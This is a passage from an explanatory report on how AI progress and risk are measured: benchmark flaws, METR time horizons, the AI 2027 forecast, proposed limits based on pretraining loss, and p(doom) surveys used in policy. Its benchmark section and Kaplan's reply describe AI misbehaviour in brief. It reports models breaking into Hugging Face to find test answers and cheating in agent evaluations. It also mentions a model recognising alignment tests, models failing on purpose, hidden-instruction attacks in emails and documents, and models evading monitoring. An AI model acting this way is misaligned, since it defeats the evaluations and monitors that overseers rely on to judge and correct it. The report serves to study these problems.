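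The estimated delay also depends on when it is measured. It grows by a month every month until somebody releases a better open model, and then it drops. CAISI's estimate of eight months was for an earlier model, so it isn't good evidence that the delay has since shrunk to three. None of these figures is precise to the month, because leading companies release models only occasionally and analysts have to guess at the progress in between. Comparisons of public models also leave out the stronger ones that companies keep for internal use.

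The right estimate depends on the decision. A company choosing between models may care about the three-month figure. A government preparing for cyberattacks should care more about the six or seven months, because defenders have roughly that long between the release of a closed model with a new hacking ability and the release of an open one that anyone can download. Neither figure is enough for export controls, because a Chinese company might stay close by using chips efficiently, renting them abroad or distilling American models, and the length of the delay doesn't show which.

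### Faults that most benchmarks share

**Leaked questions.** Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include a public test and its answers. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new school arithmetic questions to match a popular public test. Some models did markedly worse on the new questions, which suggests they had partly memorized the old ones. The best models of the time did almost as well on the new questions as on the old.

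Models that can use a computer may look for the answers during the test. OpenAI's models did this in July when they broke into Hugging Face. NIST says CAISI has published a report on how models cheat in agent evaluations, with lessons from using AI to examine transcripts. Keeping the questions secret helps, but then outsiders can't check whether they are any good.

**Test set-up.** A model's score depends on the software around it, the tools it can use and how many attempts it gets. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive puzzles, using a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, verified that score. On the standard set-up, Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, so which model looks better depends on which Astra score is quoted.

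Neither of Astra's scores is wrong. The standard set-up is better for comparing models, while the adapted one gives a better idea of what a determined user could get out of Astra. But if a law set its threshold at 75%, Astra would be above it with one set-up and below it with the other, so the law would have to specify the set-up as well as the score.

**Scores at the ceiling.** When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later Astra had a perfect score. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test can measure, and a later model can't score higher. Virginia's 98% had a similar problem. By 2026 Grother was telling audiences that a leading algorithm would always find a person who was in the database if the photograph was reasonably recent and clear. Exceptions include twins and disguises. A pass mark of 98% on good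 photographs therefore does little to distinguish between leading algorithms.

**Models that recognize tests.** A model may behave better if it detects a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour, but it makes good results harder to trust. The problem is worse for tests of whether a model will behave well than for tests of what it can do. A model that hacks into a system during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test. Failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, because it might have failed on purpose.

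### Why a shared test is still worth having

Without shared tests, officials would have to rely more on what companies choose to publish. A company can pick the benchmark, set-up and competitors that make its model look best, and leave out the rest. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 lists the developer's published results beside CAISI's own. The developer had published no results on agent security benchmarks, so CAISI used 31 publicly known attacks to test whether attackers could take over the model by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events and documents.

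NIST's face tests show the same advantage over a longer period. The agency tests any developer's algorithm for free, uses photographs the developers haven't seen, and publishes the results. The public knows about the false positives for East Asian women because NIST measured them, and vendors had little reason to advertise them. Virginia wrote a poor rule, but a legislature could write a better one using data NIST already publishes.

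ARC Prize's test also remained useful after Astra reached 100%, because people could compare that score with the 70.3% on the standard set-up and ask what caused the difference. Nobody outside OpenAI could have made that comparison if the company had reported only its best result on a private test.

This argument is weaker when the tester has an interest in the result. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and the department's head used the DeepSeek evaluation for that purpose. The measurements may still be right, but other governments have reason to want them confirmed. Running the Kimi K3 tests jointly with Britain was a good start, but it would be better to publish enough of the method for a less friendly government to repeat the tests.

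## Measures of how fast AI is advancing

A benchmark score can go from under 1% to 100% within a year, so tracking AI progress requires a measure with no maximum. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Although no law depends on either measure, a forecast that relied partly on time horizons reached the US vice president in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on loss.

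### From task times to a doubling time

METR starts by paying people to do the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, since √(1 × 4) = 2. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times, so it uses estimates.

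Next, METR runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to its success rate. A simple version of the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the length of the task for a person, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. That length is the 50% time horizon. For an invented agent with a horizon of two hours and a *b* of 1, the curve gives:

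| Time the task takes a person | Agent's chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 1.2 minutes | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height. If the points lie close to a straight line, growth is exponential, and the slope gives the doubling time.

METR published the first results in March 2025, when Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It estimates that the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

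Horizons have since grown much faster than the old pace of one doubling every seven months. In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. This is consistent with the earlier 50-minute horizon, because growing from 50 minutes to 40 hours in roughly 20 months takes 5.6 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. At the old pace, the horizon would have reached only about six hours.

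Over three years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 35, while a four-month one multiplies it by 512. Yet people confuse the two. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but METR had mentioned that rate only as a possible recent acceleration.

Even specialists have underestimated the growth. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, called her prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

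### How precise the horizons are

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and the model could already do most of the tasks in the set, which made it hard to estimate the task length at which it would fail half the time. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. If a law had set a threshold at 8 hours or at 40, nobody could have said with confidence whether Opus 4.6 was above it.

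The human times are uncertain too. METR's calculation ignores people's failed attempts and treats the average time for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis without these simplifications. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some professionals fail are harder than the successful times suggest. If all the times were too long or too short by as much as testers typically differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a published 12-hour horizon could then be about 5 hours or 28 hours.

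The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, all the horizons are too, but the doubling time stays the same. It could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data.

A steady doubling time doesn't mean steady progress, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. He points out that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent speed of earlier progress may have come from passing through this range,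 where longer tasks are only slightly harder. That can't explain the growth since early 2025, which has been at longer task lengths.

### What a two-hour horizon doesn't mean

A two-hour horizon means that an AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The name wrongly suggests that the AI can work unattended for two hours, but it usually finishes these tasks several times faster than the person would. The success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies from one task to another. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

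A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs, but horizons at higher success rates are difficult to measure. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths, and the tasks would have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent could score only 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so that a computer can score them. A new freelancer could start on one without knowing anything about the company, but most real work depends on knowing the project and dealing with other people. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other activities, including self-driving and using a computer. It found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons. METR expects horizons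 for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to the contrived tasks and to the small, biased sample of people who did them. METR has been open about the tasks being contrived, and the sample probably affects the length of the horizons more than their growth. But unrealistic tasks could distort the growth too, if developers mostly improve their models at work that a computer can score, since reinforcement learning is easiest to use on that kind of work.

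The November update gives some support to this worry. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work that Epoch AI's staff actually do, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

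*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), gives the largest estimate of the gap. It compares benchmark horizons with what OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. Naam used the scores of the best models of September 2026 on other benchmarks to estimate a horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, at an 80% success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fell to 33 and 41 when Naam compared the same models on both scales.

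The gap is real, but an 80% horizon exaggerates it. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts the 50% horizon at very roughly three hours, about a thirteenth of a working week. The 80% horizon is much shorter partly because success at OpenAI depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Some real requests may also be impossible or badly explained. If a fifth of them were, no agent could have an 80% horizon above zero, just as a few broken tasks ruin a 99% horizon.

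METR's figures are poor evidence of how much office work AI can do today, but better evidence that it is improving fast at programming tasks with checkable results. OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March, so its work has also been getting easier to automate.

### How the curve reached officials

Governments soon adopted the method. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. But the trend's most prominent reader probably learned of it through a story.

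In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. It imagines, month by month, how AI might take over AI research. In the story, AI systems become better programmers than any human in March 2027 and far surpass people at everything by the end of that year. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read it. Asked about a pause in AI development, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China might not pause too.

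That is good evidence that a senior official read the forecast, but there is no sign that it changed what the government did. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 aimed to speed up development. Believing that powerful AI is close can be a reason either to slow down or to race.

### The arithmetic behind AI 2027

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who later contributed to METR's November 2026 update, built the timeline model that accompanied the story. One of its two methods extended METR's trend. It worked roughly like this:

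1. Start with the current time horizon.
2. Estimate how long a horizon AI would need to replace the best programmers.
3. Count the doublings in between.
4. Estimate how long each doubling will take, allowing for the possibility that each is quicker than the last.
5. Adjust for AI speeding up its own development, and for the gap between benchmarks and real work.
6. Repeat with thousands of different values for the uncertain quantities, to get a range of dates.

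In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. Much of it concerned the fourth step. In the accelerating version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *d* months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is:

d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10d

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. The next table shows how long the horizon would take to reach 167 hours, or one working month.

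| Horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% quicker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 seconds | 69 months | 36 months |

Making today's AI 60 times worse delays the predicted date by 27 months under steady growth but by only 8 months under accelerating growth. The accelerating version therefore depended little on the one quantity that METR had measured. It depended mostly on the shape of the curve, which the forecasters had chosen largely by judgment. Titotal also complained that a graph the team had shared didn't come from the model.

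Lifland replied that parts of the model and its description were mistaken and changed them, but he defended the idea of acceleration. Somebody who can manage a one-month project doesn't need many new skills for a two-month one, so later doublings may well be easier. An AI that could do anything a person can would have no limit on this scale, so the horizon would have to rise sharply at some point. This is a reasonable argument that growth in the horizon will accelerate, but it doesn't show when, or that 10% is about the right figure.

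Later measurements haven't settled the dispute. The horizon doubled 5.6 times in 20 months, which fits a first doubling of 4.5 months with each later one 10% shorter than the last, but also fits a constant doubling time of 3.6 months. A year from now, the horizon would be nearly 3,000 hours (about a year and a half of work) on the first curve and 400 hours (ten weeks) on the second. METR also changed its tasks during this period, so the match with either curve may be partly luck. On real work, the story looks too fast so far. Naam finds that the story's horizons at 80% success are more than 100 times those OpenAI and Google report internally.

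### What the year alone leaves out

In December 2025 Kokotajlo's team released a new model that put the full automation of coding roughly three years later than its old model had, mainly because the new one assumed that AI would help researchers less before then. The team sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All the forecasters who signed the update think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029.

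Somebody who remembered only the year would have seen 2027 in April 2025 and 2027 again in November 2026, and might have concluded that nothing had changed. But the year meant something different each time. In the original forecast, 2027 was the *mode*, the single most likely year. Most of the team's median dates were later, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities (the figures are invented):

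| Year of arrival | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| 2026 | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% |
| 2029 | 10% |
| Later or never | 45% |

The most likely year of arrival is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 30%, and the median is 2029. An official deciding how much to spend on preparations would need the 30% figure. By November 2026 the group was making the much stronger claim that arrival in 2027 was more likely than not.

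The year also doesn't specify which event the forecast is about. Replacing the best AI researchers is a different milestone from beating top experts at virtually everything, which the team gives a 35–65% chance of happening before 2028. That wide range reflects how much the forecasters disagree, but a year makes a better headline, which is probably why the team put one in the title of its story.

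The reason for the latest change is harder for outsiders to judge than the old model. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. METR had reported days earlier that AI might be roughly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, but the published study was heavily redacted. Naam says Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence. Titotal could find the faults in the 2025 model because its code and assumptions were public, but outsiders can't yet check the estimate from Anthropic in the same way.

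### Loss and perplexity

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss.

Take a passage of four tokens, to which a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1:

loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 2.30) / 4 = 1.15

perplexity = e^1.15 ≈ 3.2

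On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, but no model can reach that on real text, because human writing isn't fully predictable.

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models on a set of text, going back to GPT-3.5. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of these losses. The last column assumes the losses use natural logarithms.

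| Stage | Loss | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Between GPT-4 and the mathematical model, the typical probability given to the right token rose by only about 16%. Nobody could have guessed from that number alone that only the second model would do new mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) does give a simple formula that predicts scores on several popular tests from the training budget. But the formula holds when developers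 keep a fixed ratio of training text to model size, and those tests don't measure the ability to do new mathematics.

### Pachocki's proposal

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, so companies should compare their progress by how well their models predict it. The paper proposes that companies adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements," and promise not to cross each limit until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, connected the idea to the White House accord of September 2026, in which companies had agreed to develop safety standards.

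A limit on loss would avoid the main fault of a compute threshold, which is that developers with better algorithms, such as Anthropic, can stay under it. If the better algorithms work by lowering the loss, the model would still reach a loss limit. Developers also watch the loss throughout training, so they could stop when they reached the limit.

Pachocki acknowledged four problems, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

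- Losses are hard to compare between companies.
- A loss doesn't correspond to any particular danger that officials could act on.
- It misses progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low it can go.

The first problem comes partly from the way models divide text. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one model splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their average losses per token are 1.2 and 1.5. Dividing by the number of letters instead would fix this. Larsen and colleagues think an independent organization could fairly easily create a shared set of text for testing every company's models. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's own curve may not account for a change in how its models split text after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape resulted from the way it was measured. OpenAI admits it had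 little unseen text to test on, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape.

OpenAI's data shows the third problem clearly. The loss of its models barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, while the time horizons of leading models rose from minutes to hours. Anyone who tracked only the loss in those years would have thought AI had stalled. The loss then fell quickly in 2026.

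### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. It runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, on overall ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praises loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

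The first is the one Pachocki had conceded, that loss ignores reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures show how badly this could go wrong. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives Anthropic's ability scores for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss | Ability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Higher | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
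| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was considerably more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the loss look worse with almost no effect on the model's usefulness. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.76 moves a tenth of the probability of every real possibility to a token that never occurs. Its loss rises by −ln(0.9), or 0.105, to about 0.87. That is most of the way back to GPT-4's figure, yet the model still ranks the real possibilities in the same order and is just as useful. Larsen and colleagues give a cruder example, a model that never produces the letter Z and therefore has infinite perplexity. An auditor would spot either trick, but a company might also have honest reasons to change how it trains a model or divides text into tokens, so it could be unclear whether it was cheating. With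 a compute threshold, by contrast, the simplest way to stay under the limit is to train a weaker model.

The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and says there is evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit meant to give safety work more time could make models less safe. But companies already have strong reasons to do as much reinforcement learning as they can, so it isn't clear how much more a limit would make them do.

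Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the danger but harder to measure. A capability score has the usual faults of benchmarks, and a model that was good at evading monitoring might also hide that skill.

The two scientists disagree less than this exchange suggests. Pachocki never proposed relying on loss alone, and Kaplan doesn't want to discard it. Both published data that their companies would normally hide from competitors.

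### Whether a limit would be worth having

Larsen and colleagues, two of whom worked on *AI 2027*, support the proposal even though they think further training alone might be enough to turn existing models into a superhuman AI researcher. They expect the limit to slow development somewhat and give companies a standard they could improve later. They also want to slow AI down now, so they aren't worried that nobody knows which loss is dangerous. People who don't share that aim have less reason to accept a limit set by guesswork.

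They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods and save them up. If someone later lifted or broke the limit, models could improve very quickly, and in the meantime a rival might steal the methods. Lorica reports a similar concern from Anthropic. Larsen and colleagues reply that nearly every way of slowing AI has this problem, and that the benefit of the delay could still outweigh the harm of faster progress afterwards. They would also like to restrict research on pretraining methods, which would be far harder to monitor than a loss.

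Companies could fix the problem with GPT-4.5 and o3 by limiting both loss and ability, and applying the rule when a model reaches either limit. If the limits were GPT-4.5's loss and an ability score of 140, this rule would have stopped GPT-4.5, o1 and o3. A rule that applied only when a model reached both limits would have stopped none of the four models in Kaplan's comparison. American officials made the mistake of requiring both in their first chip rule in 2022.

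Pachocki didn't say who would apply the limits. Larsen and colleagues want an independent judge, and auditors who can read the training code and data and try to bring out abilities that a company has hidden. These auditors would need much more access than counting training operations requires.

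## Probabilities of catastrophe in policy arguments

Measures of how capable AI is becoming don't show how likely it is to cause a disaster. People who want a figure for that usually quote somebody's *p(doom)*, a personal estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Campaigners and members of Congress have quoted such estimates, but no AI law seems to base a duty on one.

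### A survey of 2,778 researchers

The most quoted figures come from an October 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before and offered them $50 to take part. They kept the invitation vague so that it wouldn't mainly attract people with strong views about risk. They got 2,778 replies, from 15% of the working addresses. They found no sign that the low response rate had greatly distorted the results, though they couldn't rule it out.

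They asked about extinction in three ways and gave each respondent at most one version.

| What AI might do | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

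Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet its median estimate is twice as high. Nobody saw both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the two medians can't both be good estimates. A preference for round numbers may partly explain the gap. If many people answer 5% and many others 10%, a small shift in opinion can double the median. Consistent with this, the means differ much less.

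The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The 14.4% average in the last row is the earlier example of false precision. Sampling alone gives it a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points.

Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Graduates who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower estimates. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so wording may affect their answers somewhat less.

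The survey is better evidence that concern is widespread. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Most respondents thought good results from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists put the chance of an extremely bad result at 5% or more.

Later surveys are less informative than they appear. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event a version of the first question. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times that of the researchers in 2023. But they had chosen to attend an event about the subject, and they picked from ranges instead of writing in a number. The organizers had also added a note about AI advancing "unimpeded" to the question. AI had improved a great deal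 since 2023, and nobody can tell how much of the difference that explains.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. That is a reason to discount some of the low estimates, but it doesn't make the high ones right, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers.

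### A tournament that changed few minds

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts argued about such risks with *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections. It paid participants for persuading others. These were their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
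| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts disagreed even more among themselves. The top of their middle range was 48 times the bottom, so a government that trusted only experts would still have to choose which ones.

The organizers reported that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. A follow-up study traced many disagreements to views of the world that went beyond AI. At least one group's median must have been badly wrong, and informed people with money at stake argued for months without establishing which.

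The tournament couldn't reward accuracy in the usual way, because no one could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Instead, it rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts accurately. This method has worked for questions about Covid-19 policies, where more effort brought people closer to the truth. But if effort doesn't help, the method mostly rewards guessing what other people will guess. Future participants can also start from the published medians, so a later tournament might show more agreement even if no one has learned anything about AI.

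### How the estimates entered policy

Senator Bernie Sanders put one of these estimates into a bill in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens with findings to justify it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's belief that there is a "10 to 20 percent chance" of AI wiping out humanity. Most of the warnings listed alongside it are about jobs.

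The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws on matters such as approving AI products before release, sharing the economic gains and protecting local communities. One of its definitions of an AI data center requires a capacity of more than 20 megawatts and certain kinds of power or cooling equipment. The 20-megawatt threshold would therefore help determine which data centers the bill covers, but no duty in the bill depends on Hinton's percentage, which is only cited.

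Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

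The bill also forbids systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Taken literally, that phrase sets no minimum probability, so it might cover a trait with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. Most numerical limits would have made the rule narrower. Reason, which opposes the bill, also notes that the sponsors describe today's models as already able to automate research.

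Supporters of the ban used numbers more than its main sponsor did. Food & Water Watch, a campaign group, said in its petition, *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that top AI scientists gave AI "a greater than 10% chance of wiping out humanity". Some do, including Hinton, but the typical researcher in the 2023 survey gave a lower figure. When Sanders announced the coming bill, according to Common Dreams, he argued that the people building the technology admitted it could threaten humanity's future, which doesn't depend on a percentage. Sanders had called for a moratorium in March, with Hinton's figure in the findings, so the figure may have helped to justify a position he already held.

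Federal officials have used such numbers informally. Lina Khan, as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, gave a personal p(doom) of 15% and called this a form of techno-optimism. Many people who study the risk would call 15% terrifying, so people can agree on a percentage and still disagree about what it means.

The bill summarized in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) may be the proposal closest to a duty based on probability. It would have the Energy Department test AI systems for the "likelihood of incidents", but Congress hasn't passed it. The EU's law and the three American state laws depend on factors such as compute, revenue, casualties and damage, and none of them requires an estimate of the chance of extinction.

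### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't use these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so an official who acts on a probability must be able to explain where it came from. Insurers can point to thousands of similar drivers, and astronomers can use physics and data on thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often a large one should happen. A forecaster without data or a theory might still have a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor say that estimates of extinction from AI have none of this support.

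People have looked for comparable events, such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. None of them shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that every event is unique to some degree, and they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that people can sensibly give probabilities to unique events. But they object to a government restricting people on the basis of such probabilities.

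But a government that refuses to use a number still has to decide whether to let companies go on developing AI. If it lets them, it acts as though the risk were too small to justify stopping them. It may have other reasons, such as respect for the companies' freedom, but it should then be able to say roughly how large a risk would override them. This argument doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate, but it does show that officials rely on assumptions about the risk even when they don't state them.

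The tournament participants' reasons show the lack of a tested theory. Some imagined AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control, and others imagined it looking for resources in space and leaving Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think an ordinary person could have thought of most of this. They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it.

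A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty also applies to the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and think they would probably increase the risk of extinction, but they have no tested theory for that claim either. They leave possible reasons for underestimating the risk out of their discussion, and they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Putting the burden there is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small. The principle is also less clear-cut than it looks, because people who never agreed to bear the risk have an interest in their own freedom too.

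Uncertainty about which theory is right can also make a fairly high estimate reasonable. Suppose a forecaster thinks two theories are equally plausible, one giving a risk of 0.1% and the other 10%. The forecaster's overall probability is the average, about 5%, even though they see an even chance that the true risk is about 50 times lower.

### Whether a track record can help

Forecasters often use the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). If an event has a one-in-a-million chance and a forecaster says 1%, the mistake adds only about 0.0001 to the expected score. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the probability of rare dangers ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent score.

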